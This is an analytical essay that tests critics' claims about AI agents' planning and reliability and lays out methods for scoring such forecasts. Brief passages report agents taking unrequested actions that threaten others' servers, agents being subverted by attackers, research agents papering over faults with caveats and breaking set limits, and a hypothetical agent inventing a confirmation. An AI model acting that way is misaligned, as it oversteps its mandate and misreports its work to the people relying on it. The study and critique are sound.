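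Tools weaken the claim about agents further. An agent can write a program and run it on an ordinary computer, where the limit of N² × d does not apply. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems are a promising remedy and that several models together can do more than one alone. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) urges similar caution about a related family of impossibility theorems, because proving that a model must fail on some inputs does not show how often those inputs will occur in practice.

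### Acting without foreseeing the result

LeCun also argues that a system can't act sensibly unless it can predict what its actions will do, an argument that doesn't depend on errors compounding. He explains this at length in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A world model, in his sense, predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A system that has one can simulate sequences of actions and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

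According to LeCun, a pure language model just produces tokens, without any such search. He grants that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second neural network to pick the best, but he considers this a very primitive search and no longer calls those systems pure language models. He wants the search to run on abstract representations instead of text, and on several levels. His 2024 slides use a trip from New York to Paris as an example. The traveler first decides to get to the airport, then to take a taxi, then to go down to the street, without planning the whole journey footstep by footstep.

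LeCun's proposed replacement for language models, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns to predict abstract representations, and its errors can compound too. 凤凰网's *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事* (2026), a Chinese news article about a multi-level version, reports that single-level world models accumulate prediction errors on long tasks. The extra levels are meant to shorten the chain of predictions. A scaffold that splits a long task into smaller goals may do something similar for a language model, so LeCun's remedy doesn't obviously require abandoning language models.

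In 2026 LeCun applied the world-model argument directly to agents. By then he was executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that had raised more than $1 billion to build world models. In an April lecture, he said that almost no agentic systems could predict the outcomes of their actions and that this might be dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes him as calling language models "completely incapable" of such prediction, which LeCun considers the only way to build a reliable agent. Gamble's investment firm has a stake in AMI Labs.

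"Completely incapable" is too strong. Even GPT-4 correctly predicted the result of a series of Blocksworld actions almost a third of the time, though that is a poor result. The weaker claim that agents foresee consequences too poorly for dependable work is more plausible, and it can be tested. Agents can often make up for poor foresight by trying something, reading the error message and trying again. They cannot do this when an action is irreversible, so LeCun's world-model argument, like his formula, is strongest for tasks that involve such actions.

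LeCun also makes an exception for programming and mathematics. He told Gamble that reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. His 2024 slides had listed mathematics, planning and tool use among the things language models were not good for. An agent that completes long programming tasks is therefore evidence against the formula, which has no exception for code, but not clear evidence against his present position.

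In Seoul on October 12, 2026, LeCun acknowledged that AI could prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said robots still struggled with chores ten-year-olds can do without training. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds that he blamed recent security incidents involving agents mainly on weak safeguards, which he thought better system design and engineering could fix.

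At Brown he had also predicted that within five years, by 2031, researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. Because the forecast concerns human-level intelligence, even an agent that dependably finished month-long software projects would not refute it.

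## The case that agents will stay unreliable

An agent can plan well and finish long tasks and still fail too often to run unattended. The critics who raised this objection mostly granted that agents work some of the time, but they disagreed about what causes the failures and how long they will last.

### Marcus's forecast for 2025

Marcus (2025) wrote in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that AI agents would be "endlessly hyped" that year but "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". He published the forecast on January 1 and listed it among his high-confidence predictions, along with the persistence of made-up facts and reasoning errors.

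He set no threshold for either "reliable" or "very narrow". His review that August, *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025), lists what agents are supposed to do for people, such as shopping, booking travel, organizing a calendar and keeping track of their finances. An agent on general sale by December 2025 that handled most of these jobs without supervision would have refuted the forecast. It is less clear whether a very good programming agent would have done so. Marcus could call programming a narrow use, but "very narrow" poorly describes work that ranges from small scripts to operating systems.

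By August all the big companies had released agents, Marcus acknowledged, but he knew of none that was reliable. His evidence was a mixture. He quoted OpenAI's own warning that its new ChatGPT agent could make mistakes, along with complaints from disappointed users. He cited a Carnegie Mellon benchmark on which agents failed up to 70% of some tasks, and a bookkeeping test by the company Penrose, which used a year of real account data and found that errors grew over time. (Penrose had run its test before ChatGPT agent came out, as Marcus admitted.)

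Much of this evidence was anecdotal, and the man who collected it had a forecast to defend. But people who built agents were saying similar things. At a conference in Berkeley that month, Sherwin Wu, head of engineering for OpenAI's developer platform, said agents had not lived up to their promise and had barely changed his own working day (Goldman, 2025, *From OpenAI to Nvidia, researchers agree*).

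### Why Marcus expected agents to fail

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks cope badly with distribution shift, meaning cases that differ from their training data. An agent trained on thousands of ordinary hotel websites might book rooms reliably but fail on a site that asks for the number of nights instead of a departure date. Even if the agent's average success rate is high, the user cannot know which requests will differ too much from its training data.

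In the August review, Marcus called what language models do "mimicry". In his view, they reproduce the kinds of words people use while completing a task but have no concept of what it means to delete a database or invent a calendar entry. Whether an agent makes such a mistake therefore depends on what it happens to imitate. He added that tasks with many steps offer many chances for error, the same argument that LeCun expressed as a formula.

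He made the same argument about reasoning training in Fortune (2025) that February. Companies were demonstrating their new models on mathematics and programming, he wrote, probably because developers can produce huge amounts of verified data in those fields. He thought the method was unlikely to work well in the open-ended real world. This prediction is more useful than the one about hype because it covers where progress should and should not appear. Marcus would have been wrong about both the mechanism and the outcome if reasoning training had improved agents about as much on errands that no program can score as it did on code.

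His longer-range claim is less specific. He expects agents to become one of the greatest time-savers in history, but seriously doubts that language models "will ever yield the substrate we need". He wants neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, and he wants world models to be central to it.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus gave that description to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Leaked source code had shown that one component, with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, was written as conventional if-then logic. Marcus concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because Anthropic had used more data and computing power.

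This fits what Marcus had been recommending, but it is a weak explanation of the improvement. AutoGPT also surrounded its model with ordinary program logic, and it still looped all night. Separating the effect of the model from that of the scaffold would require running an old model in the new scaffold and a new model in the old one. Also, if a language model inside a scaffold counts as neurosymbolic, then so does every agent sold so far, and no agent's success could count against his doubts about language models. Marcus partly avoids this problem by treating neurosymbolic design as only the first step. He still considered Claude Code far from perfect, and thought trustworthy AI would also need explicit knowledge, better reasoning and world models.

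### From failing to untrustworthy

In the second half of 2026, Marcus turned to agents that cause harm. In an August 31 interview with Brangham (2026) for *PBS NewsHour*, he called for rules requiring companies to monitor their agents and use working sandboxes (closed environments that keep an agent off the internet). He wanted companies to be criminally liable if they neglected these precautions and harm resulted. In September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report on security incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of which are not known to have done real-world damage.

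Marcus went further on October 10, in response to a *New York Times* report about agents at Anthropic. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), he wrote that the current generation of agents "simply cannot be trusted". He wanted them taken off the market, like cars with defective brakes, until companies could fix them.

His criticism has partly shifted from "they do not work" to "they cannot be trusted". The typical agent in his August 2025 review gets the accounts wrong, while the agent he wants recalled does something nobody asked for, and does it well enough to threaten other people's servers.

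But the second complaint is as old as the first. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) traces it to Christmas Day 2022, when he compared language models to reckless bulls in a china shop. His 2025 review also covered how easily attackers could subvert agents. He still makes the first complaint, about reliability. In mid-November, he cited studies that found poor returns on AI spending as support for it, though he allowed that "there is an argument that things are improving" (Marcus, 2026, *The great Generative AI unraveling*).

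The two complaints would take different evidence to refute. A high completion rate counts against "they do not work" but hardly weakens the recall demand, since manufacturers recall cars that drive well on almost every trip. Marcus wrote on November 24 that the issue was whether anyone could control the models, not whether they were powerful. To count against him now, evidence would have to show that agents with internet access almost never take harmful actions on their own. His standard for "almost never" is strict. In 2025 he noted that attackers had beaten even the most secure agent in one large test 1.45% of the time, and added that 0.001% would still be a mess for an important public system.

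### Benchmark scores and dependable work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University came to the question of reliability by studying how researchers test agents. Benchmarks score agents on accuracy, and developers can raise their scores in ways that don't help customers.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with simple strategies. The agents debugged their code, explored alternatives or wrote reflections on their mistakes. One of the simple strategies, called warming, asked GPT-4 for a solution up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests supplied with the problem. The best agent was not significantly more accurate than warming, and one of the three cost more than 50 times as much. Kapoor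 and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown that planning or reflection caused the gains, though they left open whether such techniques would help on harder programming tasks.

Retrying works when a program can recognize a correct answer. Someone who asks an agent to book a dentist appointment has no such program, and may not want the agent to try five times. An agent that succeeds on 60% of independent tries at a task will succeed at least once in five tries 99% of the time, so it will do very well on a benchmark that allows that many tries. But it will succeed on all five only 8% of the time.

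In *Building and evaluating AI Agents That Matter*, a talk to software engineers, Kapoor (2025) made the same distinction between occasional success and dependable performance. He and Narayanan had been applying it to products since 2024. Berkman Klein Center's *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* (2024) lists reliability, cost, privacy, safety and the user interface as five problems they thought companies had to solve. In AI as Normal Technology's *New paper*, the newsletter post that announced their benchmark paper, they called assistants that handle complex tasks and perform reliably "far from a reality".

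That last remark described agents in 2024. The lasting claim is that benchmark scores overstate how useful agents are. It would have proved false if agents with high scores had worked about as well for customers as they did on the tests, or if developers had raised reliability as fast as accuracy. It could remain true even if agents improved enormously. According to a notice from the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor still thought in early 2026 that reliability was lagging, and proposed measuring it separately from accuracy.

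Their best-known work, the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), looks more broadly at AI. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and predicts that the large economic effects will take decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organizations adopt those products. Each stage moves at its own pace, and a better model directly speeds up only the first.

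In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and Narayanan use an agent that books travel to discuss unreliability as one cause of delay. In Cotra's summary of the idea, developers need the agent to fail under real conditions so that it can learn from the failures. They have to wait for that data, and few travelers will accept the risk of being stranded. A general-purpose agent trained in simulation that handled real bookings dependably from its first week would have been strong evidence against this idea.

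The essay as a whole is harder to test. It gives no probabilities, though Narayanan and Kapoor said they had tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also warned readers against adopting their view out of disappointment with GPT-5. The warning is consistent with their thesis, but it also implies that an impressive model would not count against that thesis, which can be tested only by how quickly products are developed and adopted.

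### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

In 2024 these skeptics stressed that benchmarks overstate what agents can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, which they had co-signed by 2026, argues that benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what agents do in practice, partly because researchers run them with low budgets and short time limits. It recommends testing agents on a small number of long, messy, real tasks and having people study each one closely.

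In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan also conceded that there is "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. Writing with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after the essay, they examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They counted it as part of that evidence, but objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that Google had not defined human intervention, and that nobody had checked whether the agents copied existing code.

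Their doubts now center on tasks without a clear test of success. In the summer of 2026, their group gave agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and six days. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned them based on poor data. When their own automated reviews found faults, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

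Some of the failures were simpler mistakes that a person could avoid without research judgment. The agents broke explicit limits on the length of the paper and stopped with more than half their budget for model calls unspent, though the group had encouraged them to use it. With only two papers, and reviewers who knew that a machine had written them, the test can't show how common such failures are. The group acknowledged this and disclosed that its known position in the debate might have influenced the work.

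Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, generalized the point in November. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. This is close to what Marcus wrote in *Fortune* in February 2025. The difference lies in what they infer from it. Marcus doubts that language models can ever cross the gap, while Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat their test with new models and better scaffolds. If expert reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers, or the gap in performance narrows, the November claim will be wrong. Narayanan has objected to the company he is often placed in, too. "We're not AI skeptics," he told a machine-learning conference in July, in the talk published as Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*

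### Agents that do not learn on the job

Andrej Karpathy expected dependable agents to arrive, but much later than companies had promised. Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that he found the idea promising but the execution far from reliable. He was speaking on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where he proposed replacing the industry's "year of agents" with a "Decade of the Agent", a phrase Newport later quoted in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*. Karpathy judged agents by whether they could work like an employee or an intern. He said they still lacked abilities such as computer use and continual learning, since they did not remember what a user had told them.

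A decade from October 2025 ends in 2035, so bad agents in 2026 only weakly support the forecast. To refute it, agents would have to succeed early at the general work of an employee.

Coding agents improved faster than the interview suggested. *November Inflection* (2026), by a programmer with almost four decades' experience, dates a sudden improvement in them to the month after the interview, when new models appeared. The programmer stopped writing code by hand at about that time. In a January 2026 post on X, Karpathy described going from about 80% manual coding in November to about 80% agent coding in December. He had revised his view of coding agents, but not obviously his estimate that agents able to do an employee's job were a decade away.

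Patel had centered his own argument on learning in a June 2025 essay, "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner". He had spent many hours building small tools with language models, for jobs such as tidying transcripts, and rated the results about five out of ten. A new employee might start no better, but would remember corrections, notice what keeps going wrong and improve over months, whereas the model starts every session from the same point. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one.

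One possible remedy is to let the agent keep notes, and scaffolds such as Codex already compress a long history into a shorter text. Patel doubted that a written summary could hold what a worker learns from experience, except perhaps in software, where most of the relevant context is already text. He put even odds on an AI handling his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, by 2028, and on an AI learning any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

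These are among the critics' most testable claims. An agent that steadily improved at one office's work through ordinary feedback, without anyone retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, would have been evidence against Patel's diagnosis. An agent that was dependable from the first day would also have weakened his case, since it would have had less need to learn.

### Newport's verdict on 2025

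OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that agents might join the workforce in 2025. Looking back a year later, Cal Newport, a Georgetown University computer scientist who writes about technology and work, accepted that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become impressive. But he complained that no equivalent had appeared for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

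An agent's failure with one menu is weak evidence about a whole industry, and the menu may have been unusually bad. But Newport's general claim was easy to check, because a widely used agent that did for accounting or office administration in 2025 what Claude Code did for programming would have refuted it. Newport also wrote that "we actually don't know how to build" the promised digital employees. That claim goes beyond his evidence, because cost, caution or bad design could explain a product's absence from the market for one year as well as ignorance could.

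Newport quoted Marcus and Karpathy in support. Both agreed with him about 2025, but they disagreed with each other about what comes next. Marcus told Newport that language models could never deliver on the promises, while Karpathy estimated how many years the work would take. If an agent built on a language model is reliably doing an employee's job in 2031, Marcus will have been wrong and Karpathy somewhat too cautious, but Newport's account of 2025 will not need to change.

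## How to score a claim that agents cannot do something

Whether Marcus's forecast for 2025 came true depends on what "reliable" means. A fair scorer defines the word before seeing the results, because anyone who defines it afterward can choose the meaning that gives the answer they want.

### What to write down first

The scorer starts with the critic's exact words and the date of the claim, because people who retell a claim tend to drop its qualifications. The scorer then notes whether the critic claimed that agents can never do the task, will not do it by a certain date, or cannot do it now. If the critic left the task, the class of system, the threshold for success or the deadline unclear, the scorer specifies it.

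The claim "agents can't book appointments" could refer to filling in one dentist's web form, or to dealing with any practice in the country, including those that only take bookings by phone. The system could be a model alone, which can't book anything, or a model with a browser. Success could mean one successful booking or 99 out of 100 attempts. Without a deadline, the claim also covers agents that nobody has built yet.

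Researchers often leave the class of system vague too. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of the test. Among full papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. Newspapers can therefore report a small, outdated model's failure as a failure of AI. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so the audit doesn't show that better models would have passed.

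The threshold for success should also cover what an agent does along the way. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) graded every run twice, once with the task's usual evaluator and once with a program that also read the log of the agent's actions. A run could pass the usual evaluator even when the second program flagged a fault. That program looked for faults such as a repeated request that took effect twice, as when an agent books the right appointment but pays for it twice.

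### Two readings of one sentence

The scorer can split Marcus's sentence about 2025 into parts and write a strong and a weak reading of each. The strong reading claims more, so it is easier to refute. Marcus gave no numbers, so the numbers below are only examples.

| Part of the sentence | Strong reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|
| "endlessly hyped throughout 2025" | Companies promoted agents heavily in every month of the year and exaggerated what they could do | Companies promoted agents heavily for most of the year |
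| "far from reliable" | Every agent on sale failed at least 20% of ordinary tasks | No agent on sale completed 99% of ordinary tasks without supervision |
| "except possibly in very narrow use cases" | The exception covers single fixed procedures, such as resetting a password | The exception covers whole occupations, such as programming |

An agent that completed 90% of ordinary tasks would refute the strong reading of "far from reliable" but not the weak one. The exception determines whether a coding agent's success counts against the forecast, but it is not itself a prediction, because "possibly" allows for narrow agents to work or fail. The hype claim is the least informative part, since companies can hype good products as easily as bad ones.

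A critic's other writing from about the same time can help in choosing a reading. In early 2025, Marcus predicted in *AI agents hype versus reality redux* that the year would bring only demos, and that these would not work all that reliably. This favors the strong reading of "far from reliable". He also expected agents to do a huge fraction of human knowledge work eventually, but "probably not this decade, except in narrow use cases". That forecast has a later deadline, so it needs its own entry.

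If a claim can be read two ways, the scorer should ideally leave the choice to several raters who don't know the outcome. They should pick the meaning that readers at the time would most naturally have understood. Such raters are hard to find for a famous prediction, but the scorer can at least hide the critic's name and write down both meanings before collecting evidence.

Outside raters are useful because people close to a question may judge it differently. In *Memphis* (2026), two AI models classified why agents had failed at a task, without seeing the names of the trials. They agreed with each other on 107 of 120 labels. They agreed less well with the researchers' labels, and both found more failures than the researchers had. Critics who grade their own predictions have a stake in the result. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, for example, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence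 predictions for 2025 as correct. If no panel is available, the scorer can give a separate verdict for each reading of the claim, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the reading chosen.

### What one success or one failure proves

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present or robustly present. A claim that agents cannot do something is a claim of complete absence, so one success refutes it, provided that other people can reproduce the success, the system is the kind the claim was about and nobody secretly helped it. The scorer also has to rule out luck. A model that guesses will get about half of all yes-or-no questions right, but it will hardly ever guess a valid 16-step plan. An agent that solves a new and difficult problem only once in 50 tries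 still refutes the claim that it can't solve the problem, even though it is useless for most purposes.

A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because the testers may not have drawn out the system's best performance. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, gained far more from criticizing its own Blocksworld plans when the prompt included exact instructions for checking them. Safety testing has the same problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

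Failure is still strong evidence that a task is beyond current systems when companies with a lot of money at stake have tried for years, with good tools and generous budgets. If such failures didn't count, an optimist could blame every failure on a bad prompt.

A claim that agents are unreliable needs different evidence, and only a success rate measured over many tries can settle it. A single success or failure is weak evidence, because unreliable agents sometimes succeed and reliable ones sometimes fail.

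### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it actually does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines should make the same distinction. A native English speaker who once says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, since in experiments they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

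Sometimes a failure does reflect a missing ability. Chimpanzees raised near people do not learn to speak, but this might only be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language. Researchers can test agents the same way, by removing the suspected obstacle and trying the task again.

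Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe several obstacles that can hide a language model's competence. One is too little computation, since a model may fail a problem after a short chain of thought but solve it after a longer one. Another is a test requirement that is incidental to the skill being measured. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format but may still assign a higher probability to the right answer.

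It isn't always obvious which demands are incidental. Language models matched people on puzzles that ask how a string of letters should change, by analogy with another string, but did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Some researchers concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that a scrambled alphabet forces a model to count positions, which it does badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. The strange words in Mystery Blocksworld may also mislead a model. Kambhampati's group replaced them with random strings, but researchers can also test single actions. If a model correctly predicts what "feast" does but still cannot make a plan, the vocabulary is probably not the main problem.

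Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons with people. In one study of deeply nested sentences, people outperformed language models, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", a philosopher's term for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human ability.

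Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a success just because a model's method differs from a person's. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person does it that way, whereas one that has only memorized a table of sums cannot really add, because it has no way to handle new numbers. Scorers can judge Kambhampati's complaint about retrieval by the same standard.

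Showing that an agent can do a task it failed can rebut the claim that agents cannot do that task, but not the claim that they are unreliable. If a website logs an agent out halfway through a booking, the failure is weak evidence about whether the agent can book appointments, but it still counts against the agent's reliability because the customer has no appointment.

### How many tries a reliability claim needs

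Suppose an agent completes a task 20 times in 20 tries. Its true failure rate could still be quite high, because an agent that often fails can have a lucky run. If the failure rate is π, the chance of n tries without a failure is (1 − π)^n. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for π gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. For agents it gives:

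| Tries, all successful | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

To show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 tries without a failure. If one try fails, they need 473 in total.

Skeptics have the easier job, because it takes far fewer tests to show that an agent misses a reliability standard, such as a 1% failure rate, than to show that it meets one. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would fail two or more times in 20 tries only about 1.7% of the time, so two failures in 20 are good evidence that the true rate is higher. A lack of proof that an agent is dependable, however, may only mean that nobody has run enough tests.

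The formula assumes that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots, warns that trials may share a setup or an operator, so that something that helps one trial also helps the others. It also notes that the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% may be noise when each system had only 20 trials.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares three measures. Pass@1 is the chance of success on a single try, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Claims that agents "cannot" do something are about pass@k, while claims that they are unreliable are mostly about pass^k.

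In one of their examples, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three-quarters of its work and 80% of the time on the task that makes up the remaining quarter. Its pass@1 is 35%. If it had a 35% chance on every task, it would succeed three times in a row about 4% of the time. It actually does so about 13% of the time, almost always on the easier task. Reversing the mix would raise pass@1 to 65% without any change to the agent. Running the same tasks more often cannot correct a mix that doesn't represent the work customers need.

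Some failures are also worse than others, but a success rate counts them all the same. So *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also evaluates whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy and whether it hands a task back when it should. An agent that reports it could not make a booking has still failed, but it has done less harm than one that invents a confirmation.

### Scoring probabilities

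When a forecaster gives a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened:

score = (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. If a critic gives a 10% chance that an agent will handle a company's taxes by a certain date, the critic scores 0.01 if no agent does and 0.81 if one does. A critic who says 0% scores 0 or 1.

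Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure for weather forecasts. His version adds the squares for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice as large. In his example, a forecaster gave the chance of rain on ten occasions, and it rained on three of them. Halving his figures, and adding a forecaster who always rules out rain, gives these averages:

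| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% chance of rain every time | 0.30 |
| 30% chance of rain every time | 0.21 |
| The forecaster's actual probabilities | 0.095 |

The forecaster who always says 0% is right seven times out of ten but has the worst score. Brier warned that forecasters who say only 0% or 100%, without the skill to justify it, fool only themselves.

The score means little for a single forecast. Patel's even odds that an AI will handle his business's taxes by 2028 will score 0.25 whether or not it happens.

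Most claims about agents use words such as "never" or "far from", and people disagree about what numbers those words mean. In a survey described in Collins's *How likely is “likely”?*, the middle 90% of answers for "likely" ran from 55% to 90%. Even "always" ranged from 90% to 100%, so "never" might mean anything from 0% to 10%. Experts disagree too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, perhaps because a much smaller chance of an avalanche already seems high. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested ways of showing numbers alongside such phrases to reduce the confusion.

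A scorer who turns Marcus's "high confidence" into 95% would be grading a number that Marcus never gave. It is safer to use the Brier score only for stated probabilities and to give verbal claims a verdict without a numerical score.

### The forecaster who expects no change

A critic can be right most of the time without knowing much. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army issued 2,803 predictions of whether a tornado would occur, and more than 96% were correct. But he would have been right 98.2% of the time by always predicting no tornado (Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*).

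Finley did have skill. He predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, or 55%, and gave false alarms on only 2.6% of the occasions when there was no tornado. Ebert and Milne recommend subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives Finley 52 points out of 100 and gives zero to someone who always predicts no tornado.

If a critic predicts every January that no agent will master a certain job that year, and an agent first does so in the fifth year, the critic has been right four times out of five. Someone who always expects no change would get the same score. To do better, a critic must also predict what will change, as Marcus did about reasoning training. Optimists should likewise be compared with a forecaster who says every year that the breakthrough is about to arrive.

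### Undated and revised claims

The claim "Language models cannot plan" has no deadline. A scorer can separately judge whether it was true of the models that existed when the critic made it, so a critic who described the models of 2023 correctly gets credit for that. The rest of the claim covers later models, and it stays open until one of them succeeds at planning.

Critics also revise their claims, as LeCun did when he made an exception for programming and mathematics. The original claim keeps its wording and verdict, and the revised one gets a separate, dated entry. The critic can then get credit for learning from evidence, but the earlier mistake still counts. Changes that other people make to a claim don't count. Marcus, in *Review of past predictions*, expected people to keep trying to weaken the definition of artificial general intelligence in 2025. Scorers should be just as suspicious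 when someone quietly raises the standard for "reliable" after agents have met the old one.

### Results that mislead

A system can pass a test because it has already seen the answers. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 ChatGPT studies, which estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year. A high score on a leaked test therefore does not refute Kambhampati's charge of memorization. Failing such a test still supports the skeptic's claim, because the system failed despite its advantage.

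A critic can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose agents fail at week-long tasks, as LeCun's formula suggests they will, but only because websites log them out every night. The forecast is correct, but the explanation gains no support and will lead to bad predictions once somebody fixes the logins. Scorers should therefore judge the outcome and the reason separately. The reason often implies other predictions that researchers can check, such as the exponential decline in LeCun's formula.

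### The four verdicts

Each claim gets one of four labels:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held | The evidence supports the claim on the reading that raters chose, or on both readings if there were no raters |
| Held in part | Some parts of the claim were right and others wrong, or the weak reading survived and the strong one did not |
| Fell | A reproducible success refuted a "cannot" claim, or the measured rate or the outcome at the deadline contradicted another kind of claim |
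| Not yet decidable | The deadline has not passed, nobody has run a suitable test, or the claim covers future systems and no success has refuted it |

"Held in part" is the label most open to abuse, because some part of almost any claim is true. Marcus thought his prediction that 2024 would be seen as a year of AI disillusionment deserved partial credit because, though overstated, it had proved true for some people. The label should apply only if informed people could have doubted the true part at the time. If only the part about hype in Marcus's 2025 sentence held, "held in part" would be too generous.

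A score of "not yet decidable" gives credit to neither side. It should state what would settle the claim, such as a deadline or a test someone could run. If nothing could settle the claim as the critic worded it, it will stay undecided however much agents improve.

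## How published scorecards have graded AI predictions

Several people have published scorecards of AI predictions, often grading their own. Most of the predictions they scored concern companies, robots or AI in general, and only a few concern agents, so the scorecards can't show whether the skeptics were right about agents. They do show how much a forecaster's record depends on who picks the predictions and how strictly the judge reads them.

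### One list, two scores

In March 2024 Marcus tweeted seven short predictions about AI, none of which mentioned agents. In his year-end review, he called all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat because OpenAI had announced o3, a strong new reasoning model, that December but had not released it. He later claimed seven out of seven and asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum about AI and rationality, for a critique. Habryka scored the predictions at 3.25 out of seven.

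Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version fitted 2024 better. He then gave each prediction up to one point:

| Prediction for 2024 | Score | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 | He counted more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models arrived |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
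| Very little moat (lasting advantage over rivals) | 0.8 | Unclear, but closer to true than false |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Nobody found one |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies everywhere rushed to adopt AI |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | 0.1 | A few companies, above all the chipmaker Nvidia, made huge profits |

The inversion test makes it harder to score vague wording generously, because a scorer who has to describe what "not modest" adoption would have looked like can no longer fit the word "modest" to whatever happened. But the result still depends on how the scorer words the opposite and what they count. Habryka defined the opposite as adoption that was either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in US history, and he thought adoption in 2024 was clearly among the fastest. Some people who replied sided with Marcus because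 they counted only companies that had succeeded in using AI, while Habryka had counted companies that were trying to use it.

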